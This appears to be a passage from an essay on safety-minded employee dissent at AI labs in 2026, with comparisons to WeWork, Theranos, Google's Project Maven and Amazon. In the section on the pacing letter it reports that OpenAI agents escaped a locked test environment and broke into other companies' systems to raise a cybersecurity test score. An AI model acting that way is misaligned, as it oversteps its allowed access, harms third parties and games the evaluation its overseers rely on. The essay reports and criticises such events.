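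Staff also had a financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, around three times its value early that year. A stake worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could now bring about $3 million, or perhaps nothing if the company collapsed. Signing carried little risk, because nobody would have to leave if the threat worked, while the few who refused would stand out. Even Sutskever signed, after saying he regretted his part in the dismissal, though he has since stood by it.

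Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and the tender offer went ahead. Many of the signers may have cared about safety but thought the board had acted incompetently, since it had explained so little. But the board could not use its legal power to put the mission first once nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors could face the same threat, from employees with far more money at stake.

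### Warnings from 2024 to February 2026

In 2024 Leike resigned from OpenAI and Kokotajlo helped write the Right to Warn letter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, had sent directors a memo about weak security, and he said the company gave him a formal warning for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak and denied that his security concerns were the reason. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he had reportedly complained in an internal message that OpenAI was becoming more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use.

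Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, was one of several more people who spoke out in the second week of February 2026. He resigned and published his farewell letter. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma was holding Anthropic to its own values, but he didn't name a decision that had betrayed them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked this vagueness, which also left Anthropic with no specific charge to answer or problem to correct.

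Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the company might already be eroding its principles to keep people using ChatGPT for longer. Like Sharma, she held her employer to its stated values, but her objection was much more specific. OpenAI kept the advertisements and said they did not influence ChatGPT's answers.

Hieu Pham, who was still working at OpenAI, wrote on X that he finally felt the existential threat from AI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) adds that OpenAI had just disbanded its mission alignment team, created to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. None of the objections raised the week Pham posted visibly changed a decision at either company.

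Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees also sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still signed an agreement with the Pentagon, but it announced limits. It may have wanted them for its own reasons, though having none would have been awkward with so many employees protesting.

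### The letter on pacing AI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives the letter's full wording.

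A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list from the day of publication has 1,134 names or anonymous entries.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | A senior signer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
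| Others | 18 | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab |

The number of signers had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) also lists xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signers' employers.

The letter's signers addressed the government and made no demands of their employers. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company and cited its mission in doing so, thezvi reports. Employees who signed were agreeing with management that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone.

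Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 in all, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others evidently thought a public signature could harm them even when their chief scientist or chief executive had also signed.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers didn't call for a pause and disagreed among themselves. Seventy of them left comments. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI without careful planning could do more harm than good.

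A few comments came closer to criticizing an employer. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing" to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI noted that the company had said democratic processes should decide the pace of progress. He argued that they can't do so unless the public knows much more about how labs train and use their models.

The letter's effect is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer while they investigated what their models had done. But Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause, so the company might well have done so without the letter. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, but he had signed the letter himself.

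### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes Coxon's explanation of why people kept building something they feared. He wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". By his account, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety.

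Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected the pressure to lead to cut corners and skipped steps in oversight. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) similarly writes that Coxon thought the safety work was real but inadequate for the pressure the company was under. Coxon also mentioned what sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. This is how high enmity makes a team less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

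Coxon said Anthropic's staff must work there for six months before any equity vests, so he left two months too early to own any. That helped him answer people who suspected a marketing stunt, because he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's value rose. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could probably afford to resign more easily than most people his age. But he could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then published the same warning, so his choice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

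Coxon's post had over 115 million views within about a day. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts it as at least the fifth notable safety resignation or mass statement since 2023. Earlier warnings had been just as stark, but this time people still working at the company publicly agreed with Coxon.

### Hubinger's estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

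State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that many headlines left out his view that the risk from current models is low. He was worried about future systems that can improve themselves. The number is a considered guess, and other researchers put the risk far lower, but it isn't unusual in the field. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

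Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said companies keep building AI anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Hubinger's and Marks's posts would be astonishing in most industries, and Anthropic is not known to have punished either of them. But Amodei, the chief executive, had already given an estimate similar to Hubinger's, so Hubinger was not contradicting him. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan was more awkward for the company than his estimate. Neither he nor Marks asked Anthropic to cancel a model or stop a training run, so their posts don't show how it would treat a public objection to a particular decision.

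State of AI doubts that Anthropic arranged any of this as publicity, because no bank handling a public offering would want such a headline a few weeks beforehand. The posts also made it harder for Anthropic to leave the risk of extinction out of its prospectus, since its alignment lead would have publicly contradicted the document. Anthropic's lawyers may have planned to include it anyway.

### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

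David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he explained why he had resigned after three and a half years, when he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. He argued that the problem was OpenAI's culture, which one more rule would not fix. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted frontier labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

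Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The policy works well when mistakes are small and reversible, as they mostly were in 2022, but Robinson argued that they no longer are.

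OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This hardly answers him, because he accepted that the company fixes problems once it finds them, but objected that it found so many of them only after they had done damage. A better reply would have named a class of system that OpenAI will not deploy until it has ruled out certain failures.

Robinson repeated that the "culture is broken" in an NPR interview a week later. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Simon (2026) introduced him as the latest tech employee to quit over AI safety. Shortly before he resigned, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection between the two events. But as with Aschenbrenner, outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting secrets or removing critics,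 and employees who are unsure may keep quiet.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asked his readers whether they were doing the same.

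Bengio argued that safety efforts at the companies are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He didn't believe each leading company's claim that it must build transformative AI before the others, or before China, because in his view none of them is prepared to do so safely. He conceded that staff have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

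Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote in his essay that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Like OpenAI when it recruited in 2015, he offered a noble purpose, a non-profit without shareholders and the prospect of changing history. His optimism about LawZero deserves the same caution as any founder's, though the resemblance is no reason to reject his argument.

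The case for staying depends largely on who would take over the job. Suppose a safety researcher lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million, and a replacement would lower it by 6 in a million. Leaving then raises the chance by 4 in a million, and makes sense if the researcher can lower it by more than that elsewhere. If nobody suitable would take the job, leaving raises the chance by the full 10 in a million. The calculation is different for someone like Coxon, whose work made models more capable, because a worse replacement would slow the lab down. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for people who build models than for those who test them for danger.

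Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses its best critics. If every employee who worried about extinction followed Bengio's advice and left, the labs would have fewer people willing to stop a dangerous release. The labs might also find it harder to hire and to reassure the public, which could slow them down, but this would affect rivals that never employed such people much less.

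Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton hopes that outside inspection can change the companies' incentives, and worries that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. An inspector with good access keeps some of an insider's knowledge without depending on the lab for pay.

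### A mission as a standard and as a reason to stay

Many objectors, including Hitzig and Wolfe at OpenAI and Sharma at Anthropic, cited their company's own mission or principles when criticizing it. A mission also attracts people who are likely to object. Coxon, for example, chose Anthropic for its safety reputation and left when he decided that no company could be trusted with the technology. State of AI suggests that a lab that recruits people who take the risk of extinction seriously will occasionally employ someone who acts on that concern.

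But the same mission can persuade people to stay in a job they think may be dangerous. An engineer at an ordinary software company who thought its product might kill everyone would not have this reason to stay. Coxon told *TIME*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that his colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Anthropic's claim to be the most careful lab makes this easier to believe.

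There is less evidence that a mission makes objection look disloyal. The clearest example is from 2023, when OpenAI staff said that the directors who had tried to restrain Altman had betrayed the mission. At Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks could agree publicly with a colleague who had just denounced the company. Employees there may still feel that criticising a decision would help a less careful rival, but no public case shows managers treating an objector as disloyal for that reason.

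A strong safety mission seems to make it easier for staff to talk about danger but harder for them to leave or demand a halt because of it. Benton's former colleagues were terrified of what they were building but kept working on it. The November 2023 crisis also fits this pattern, although so much money was at stake that the mission alone shouldn't be blamed.

### Comparing labs by their public dissent

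The 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter equalled about 10% of the 5,300 people the company employed by November, and were a larger share of its staff when they signed. Only 191 people signed at Google, although Google DeepMind alone employs thousands, and 62 signed at Meta. This fits the idea that a safety mission attracts worried people and lets them speak. But signing was also safest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, and some employees there may have signed to fit in.

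Staff have also raised serious objections at labs without a strong safety mission. In December 2020 Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest, and Google's chief executive apologised for how the company had handled her departure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, though he thought Google had behaved responsibly. In February 2026 former xAI employees told The Verge anonymously that the company neglected safety.

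Objectors at these companies had weaker safety promises to quote, so they relied more on professional standards or their own reputations. Nolan notes that few departing staff had publicly criticized Anthropic before 2026. OpenAI had received most of the public criticism from departing staff. Anthropic may have given people less to complain about, or its mission may have kept them loyal. The rising value of their equity is another possible explanation.

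The number of public objections doesn't show how many staff object or how often managers satisfy them, because it leaves out staff who say nothing and disputes that managers resolve in private. Suppose 200 people at one lab object to its decisions, managers satisfy 150 of them, and 10% of the rest go public. At another lab, 50 people object, managers satisfy none of them, and 10% go public. Five people go public at each lab, although the first has four times as many objectors and its managers satisfy most of them.

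Laws such as California's SB 53 require large labs to brief their directors on safety reports from staff, but don't require the labs to publish how many reports they receive. A yearly count of the safety objections employees raise inside each lab, and the decisions managers change as a result, would be far more informative than a list of resignations.

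## Comparisons with earlier technology companies and booms

Many earlier technology companies also told investors and recruits that they would change the world. Unlike any of the leading AI labs so far, these companies have been through a long fall in value, and enough time has passed to see what happened to their share prices, their employees' equity and the people who objected.

### The dot-com boom

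In the late 1990s, hundreds of companies hoped to profit from the internet, and some changed their names to sound like internet companies. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) measured how investors responded to 95 companies that adopted internet-related names between June 1998 and July 1999. For each company, they calculated the abnormal return, the part of a share's gain that general market movements don't explain.

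Over the ten trading days around the announcement, these returns added up to about 74% on average, on top of any rise in the market. The gain was about as large for companies that had little to do with the internet as for real internet businesses.

Cooper and colleagues found no sign that prices fell back afterwards and described the increase as permanent. But all these companies changed their names before the crash. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology shares, peaked in March 2000, lost 78% of its value by October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover.

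After the crash, companies began to remove internet references from their names, and investors rewarded that too. Rau's *Name Changes* reports abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around these announcements. A company that changes its name may also be changing its business, so part of each rise could have been justified, but it is unlikely that entering the internet business and leaving it were both such good decisions. Rau concludes that managers time these changes to take advantage of investors' biases.

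This is good evidence that investors in a boom will pay for mere association with a fashionable technology. It applies better to small companies that add "AI" to their names than to the labs, which sell AI to millions of people. It also means that high prices for anything connected with AI are poor evidence that investors find a particular lab's vision convincing.

Martens, Jennings and Jennings (2007), in *Do the stories they tell get them the money they need?*, analysed every prospectus from initial public offerings in three high-tech industries between 1996 and 2000. They found that how a company described its identity, explained the reasoning behind its plans and connected itself to wider developments all affected its ability to raise capital, even after they allowed for the factors that earlier research had emphasised.

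A company with a clear story may also have clear plans and good managers, so the study can't prove that the story itself brought in the money. It also covers only the boom and its peak. Pan (2018), in *Linguistic Strategies of Entrepreneurial Firms and Financial Resource Acquisition*, found a similar pattern among 679 American companies that went public between 2004 and 2015. Companies did better in their offerings if their prospectuses used more concrete words, which give specific detail, or more imagery words, which evoke a picture or a sound. How much the imagery helped depended on how busy the market for new shares was. The Weinberg Center, a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, describes later research that also links imagery to investors' enthusiasm.

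Amodei's prediction that cancer and Alzheimer's will soon be "relics of the past" is vivid in this sense, and so is a colony on Mars. But *Hype* (Rady, Townsend and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of AI start-ups which found that a claim can sound visionary from one company and delusional from another. A lab with good models and famous founders can probably say things to investors that would ruin an unknown company.

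The influence can also run from money to visions. Kotak's *How Tech Companies See Themselves*, an investment bank's study, scored the language of technology companies' prospectuses. Companies that went public at market highs such as 1999 and 2020, or late in a cycle of private investment, tended to use more visionary language. Many of them were losing money, so they had no profits to write about. The bank advises companies on how to present themselves and its scoring is rough, but the finding is plausible. If it is right, investors' eagerness has made the labs' visions in 2026 somewhat grander, and those visions have in turn made investors more eager.

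### WeWork

In 2019, one of the years that Kotak picks out, WeWork stated in its August prospectus that its mission was to "elevate the world's consciousness". The company took long leases on office buildings and rented out desks and rooms for short periods. SoftBank, which later became one of OpenAI's largest investors, had invested in WeWork that January at a valuation of $47 billion.

*Assets need audiences* explains how private companies reach such prices. Venture capital firms construct a story about a company's value and gather a circle of investors prepared to accept it, hoping to sell later at a large profit. A private company therefore needs only a few believers. WeWork, for example, relied mainly on SoftBank.

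WeWork's prospectus made its accounts public. The company had lost about $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion. Adam Neumann, its co-founder and chief executive, had special shares that gave him control of the company. He also partly owned buildings that WeWork leased, and a company he controlled had charged WeWork $5.9 million for the right to the word "We".

Within weeks, bankers were discussing a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion for WeWork. Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September, and six days later the company withdrew its offering. SoftBank rescued it in October at a valuation of about $8 billion, 83% less than in January.

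Reporters mocked WeWork's line about consciousness, but investors had better reasons not to invest. The company's losses and Neumann's private dealings would have been just as bad with a modest mission. The vision probably helped while only a small group of investors set the price, but it lost most of its influence once anyone could read the figures. The sociology of expectations would lead us to expect this.

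WeWork's finances also resemble Anthropic's in one respect that has nothing to do with either company's mission.

| | WeWork, mid-2019 | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at a yearly rate | About $3.1 billion | About $81 billion |
| Future spending commitments | $47 billion, for office leases | $900 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure |
| Commitments for each dollar of yearly revenue | About $15 | About $11 |
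| Revenue growth over the previous year | About 100% | About 1,200% |
| Result of the share offering | Withdrawn | Sold above the planned price |

WeWork and Anthropic both promised to pay suppliers for years while their customers could leave quickly. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic could have the problem that WeWork had when offices emptied in 2020. However, WeWork was losing about a dollar for every dollar of revenue, whereas Anthropic has reported an adjusted operating profit. Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster. If it kept growing by 1,200%, Anthropic's commitments could soon be ordinary relative to its revenue, but the company can't count on growing that fast for long.

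WeWork's staff had accepted part of their pay in equity, much of it options. As part of its rescue of the company, SoftBank offered to buy up to $3 billion of shares from employees and other holders at $19.19 each. Many employees had options to buy shares at a higher price than that, so the offer was worth nothing to them. Someone with options on 10,000 shares at $30 would have lost $108,100 by buying the shares and selling them to SoftBank. In November 2019 WeWork also announced about 2,400 job cuts.

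SoftBank cancelled the purchase in April 2020. It said that less than 10% of the shares offered for sale came from employees, and that Neumann and a few large investors stood to gain the most. A legal settlement revived about half of the purchase the next year. Before the prospectus appeared, Neumann had reportedly raised about $700 million by selling some of his shares and borrowing against others. WeWork went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

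Equity stops giving staff a reason to stay once it becomes worthless. In November 2019 more than 150 WeWork employees formed a group called the WeWorkers Coalition and published a letter criticising the company's leaders. This fits the prediction that staff will speak more freely when they have less equity to lose. But the group mainly asked for fair severance pay and a say in the company's future, and people who expect to lose their jobs have other reasons to organise.

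Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are better protected than WeWork's were, because tender offers and Anthropic's listing have already let them sell some shares. Recent recruits are the most exposed, because their grants reflect this year's prices. A large fall in a lab's value would show managers how many of these recruits had joined for the mission. If the value fell by 83%, a grant worth $1 million when they joined would be worth $170,000.

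### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. She spoke of a world in which nobody would have to say goodbye too soon to someone they loved. Investors put in more than $700 million, and by 2014 they valued the company at about $9 billion.

Holmes used the same mission with her staff. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that she told employees their testing device was the most important thing humanity had ever built, and that anyone who didn't believe this should leave. In Hirschman's terms, she offered sceptics exit (leaving) instead of voice (raising objections).

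Comparing an AI lab to Theranos because both promised to save lives ignores the most important difference, which is that the labs' products work and Theranos's blood-testing device did not. The device could perform only a few kinds of test and often got them wrong, and Theranos secretly ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Customers use the AI labs' products every day to write software, and anyone with a proof checker can confirm many of the theorems that AI has proved.

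The comparison with Theranos is more useful for understanding how staff come to object. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung both joined the company in the autumn of 2013, soon after university. They saw its devices repeatedly fail quality checks and colleagues throw out awkward results as outliers until the devices passed. Meanwhile, the company was using these devices on patients.

Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes and wrote under a false name to a New York state regulator. Holmes passed his email to Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, who sent Shultz a scathing reply. Cheung raised the failed checks with managers, including Balwani, with no more success. Shultz and Cheung both resigned in April 2014. They also told Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary of state who sat on Theranos's board, about their concerns, but he believed Holmes.

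Shultz and Cheung both spoke to Carreyrou in confidence, but Theranos worked out that Shultz was a source. Its lawyers pressed him to sign statements and threatened to sue him. He refused to sign, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs. His relationship with his grandfather suffered for years. Cheung received a threatening legal letter at a temporary address that hardly anyone knew, which convinced her that someone had been following her.

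In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors found serious failings at Theranos's laboratory, and the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate in 2016. Theranos voided two years of results from its devices and closed in 2018. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and Balwani of defrauding investors and patients. A federal judge sentenced Holmes to more than eleven years in prison and Balwani to nearly thirteen.

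Cheung had admired Holmes and joined partly because of the mission. The mission also gave her a reason to object, because a company that exists to protect patients can't easily defend sending them false results. Coxon's path at Anthropic was similar, though he accused the company of gambling with the future, not of fraud.

All three objectors were also new. Shultz and Cheung had worked at Theranos for well under a year, so on a standard vesting schedule they would not yet have owned any shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months. New employees have less to lose, and they may notice things their colleagues no longer see. But three cases can't establish a rule, and many new employees at all these companies did not object.

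Shultz and Cheung had two advantages that people at AI labs mostly lack. They could check a suspect result by running the same blood on an ordinary machine. An engineer who thinks next year's model will be dangerous has no such test and must argue from a forecast. Cheung could also report to an agency that could inspect the laboratory and close it. California's attorney general can now receive reports from some lab staff, but has no comparable power to shut down a model that seems unsafe.

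Some of the labs' claims resemble those of Theranos more closely. A customer can see whether a model writes working code, but has to take the company's word that it ran its safety tests properly. An engineer who saw colleagues discard failed safety tests until a model passed would be in much the same position as Cheung. No leading lab is publicly known to have done this. If one did, the problem would be harder to discover than at Theranos because the product would work, giving customers no obvious reason for suspicion.

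### Google and Project Maven

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, began their letter to investors in the company's 2004 prospectus by warning that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they argued that a company that does good things for the world will serve its shareholders better in the long run, even if it gives up some short-term gains. They also defended a share structure that gave them and other insiders ten votes per share.

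The letter was addressed to investors, but employees had suggested the motto a few years earlier in a discussion of the company's values. Employees also later used it most forcefully.

In early 2018 many Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google said the technology was for non-offensive uses, but employees who objected feared that it would help the military choose whom to kill. By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", and the number later passed 4,000. The signatories cited the company's motto and asked Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

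They won most of what they asked for. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract after March 2019. It also published AI principles, promising not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit these principles.

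The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, so the Google employees who protested changed what their company did but didn't keep the technology from the military. Anthropic similarly argues that if it paused AI development alone, other companies would continue. Whether such a protest succeeds depends on what the objectors want, because someone who refuses to help build a weapon may be satisfied even if another company builds it.

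The 4,000 signers were less than 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees, so they didn't succeed through numbers alone. The contract was small for Google, reportedly worth at least $9 million when its parent company took in about $137 billion that year, though managers hoped it would lead to much larger military contracts. But AI researchers were scarce, and rivals would happily have hired anyone who left over Maven.

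This fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which it isn't worth alienating valuable workers over a contract that adds little to profits. Under the model, staff should have less influence when a contract is worth more or when they are easier to replace, and Google's later history broadly supports this.

| Protest | What staff wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly, 2018 | Ethical review of a planned censored search engine for China | About 1,400 people signed a letter; Google later ended the project, which politicians had also attacked |
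| Walkout, November 2018 | Changes to how Google handled sexual harassment | About 20,000 people took part; Google stopped forcing such complaints into private arbitration; two organisers said it retaliated against them, which it denied, and both left in 2019 |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | An end to contracts with military organisations | About 200 people signed; months later, some told *TIME* they had received no meaningful response |
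| Project Nimbus, 2024 | An end to a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government | Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices and kept the contract |

Google shares the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract with Amazon, but even half of that is far more than Google was earning from Maven. By 2024 Google had also cut 12,000 jobs, so its employees had less reason to think they were indispensable. Unlike the Maven letter, the sit-ins disrupted work, which made it easier for managers to justify firing people.

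In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Anthropic used the same kind of argument a year later to drop its promise to pause. Google's promises were the most important thing the Maven protesters had won, but they lasted less than seven years, and the protesters had no power over changes to the policy.

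Maven is still the best precedent for safety dissent at the labs, because it involved AI, a specific decision and an employer that had publicly promised to be good. But Google's staff were in a stronger position than lab employees, because their shares were easy to sell as soon as they vested and the disputed contract was a tiny part of the business. Google could drop the contract and remain very profitable, whereas employees who ask Anthropic or OpenAI not to train the next model are objecting to the company's core business.

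Dissent at the labs may therefore work better against particular uses and customers than against the pace of development. This fits the events of February 2026, when OpenAI announced limits on military use but no one stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

### Visions that came true

Some companies with grand missions, like Amazon, have succeeded, so comparing the labs only with notorious failures such as WeWork and Theranos makes such missions look like more of a warning sign than they are. In his first letter to shareholders, covering 1997, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos wrote that it was still "Day 1" for the internet and that he would put long-term growth ahead of short-term profit. The company was losing money, and sceptics expected it to go bankrupt.

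Bezos was right about online shopping, but Amazon's shares fell 94%, from about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in September 2001. People who bought at the peak waited almost ten years to get their money back. By the end of 2024, each of those $107 shares was worth about $4,390, after adjusting for a later share split. That is 41 times the peak price, a return of about 16% a year for 25 years.

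During the internet boom, companies similarly raised money on the claim that the internet would change how people shop, work and communicate. The claim was correct, but many of these companies disappeared anyway, and shareholders in some of the survivors lost money for a decade. Investors who are right about a technology can still choose the wrong company or pay too much for its shares.

*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure systematically how often corporate promises come true, which a few well-known examples can't show. In 50 pre-IPO filings from 2011 to 2025, human annotators found an average of about 100 forward-looking claims each. The annotators then checked 1,000 of these claims, mostly against the companies' later reports.

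| Outcome | Share of all 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 36.9% |
| Partially delivered | 29.6% |
| Not delivered | 3.1% |
| Reversed | 0.7% |
| Impossible to determine | 29.7% |

Among the claims with a clear outcome, companies had fully delivered just over half and had failed outright or reversed course on about 5%. Claims about a company's mission or benefits to society did slightly better than average, with 39.7% delivered. Claims about market opportunity did worst, at 25.8%.

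These figures are probably too flattering. The companies wrote most of the evidence themselves, and companies are more likely to report successes than failures. Many of the claims are also modest, such as a games company's statement that it regularly adds new content. Kannan and colleagues chose companies whose filings included a letter from a founder or chief executive, because such letters contain a lot of aspirational language. The sample therefore doesn't represent companies in general. A company could also deliver on dozens of small claims and fail at the one that persuaded people to invest, as WeWork did despite opening hundreds of offices.

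Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that the promises in a prospectus are usually empty. Nearly a third of the claims had no clear outcome, some because it was too early to judge them and others because nobody could say what would count as success. "Elevate the world's consciousness" belongs in the second group, along with several of the labs' promises.

People remember the earlier companies for their unusual outcomes, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI lab is to fail, but they do show what is possible. A stated value helped Google employees stop a profitable contract, and managers at Theranos deceived patients despite the company's noble mission. Amazon's history may be the most relevant to people who work at the labs. An engineer at Anthropic could be right that AI will transform the world and that the company will help bring this about, and still see their equity lose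 90% of its value and take most of a decade to recover.
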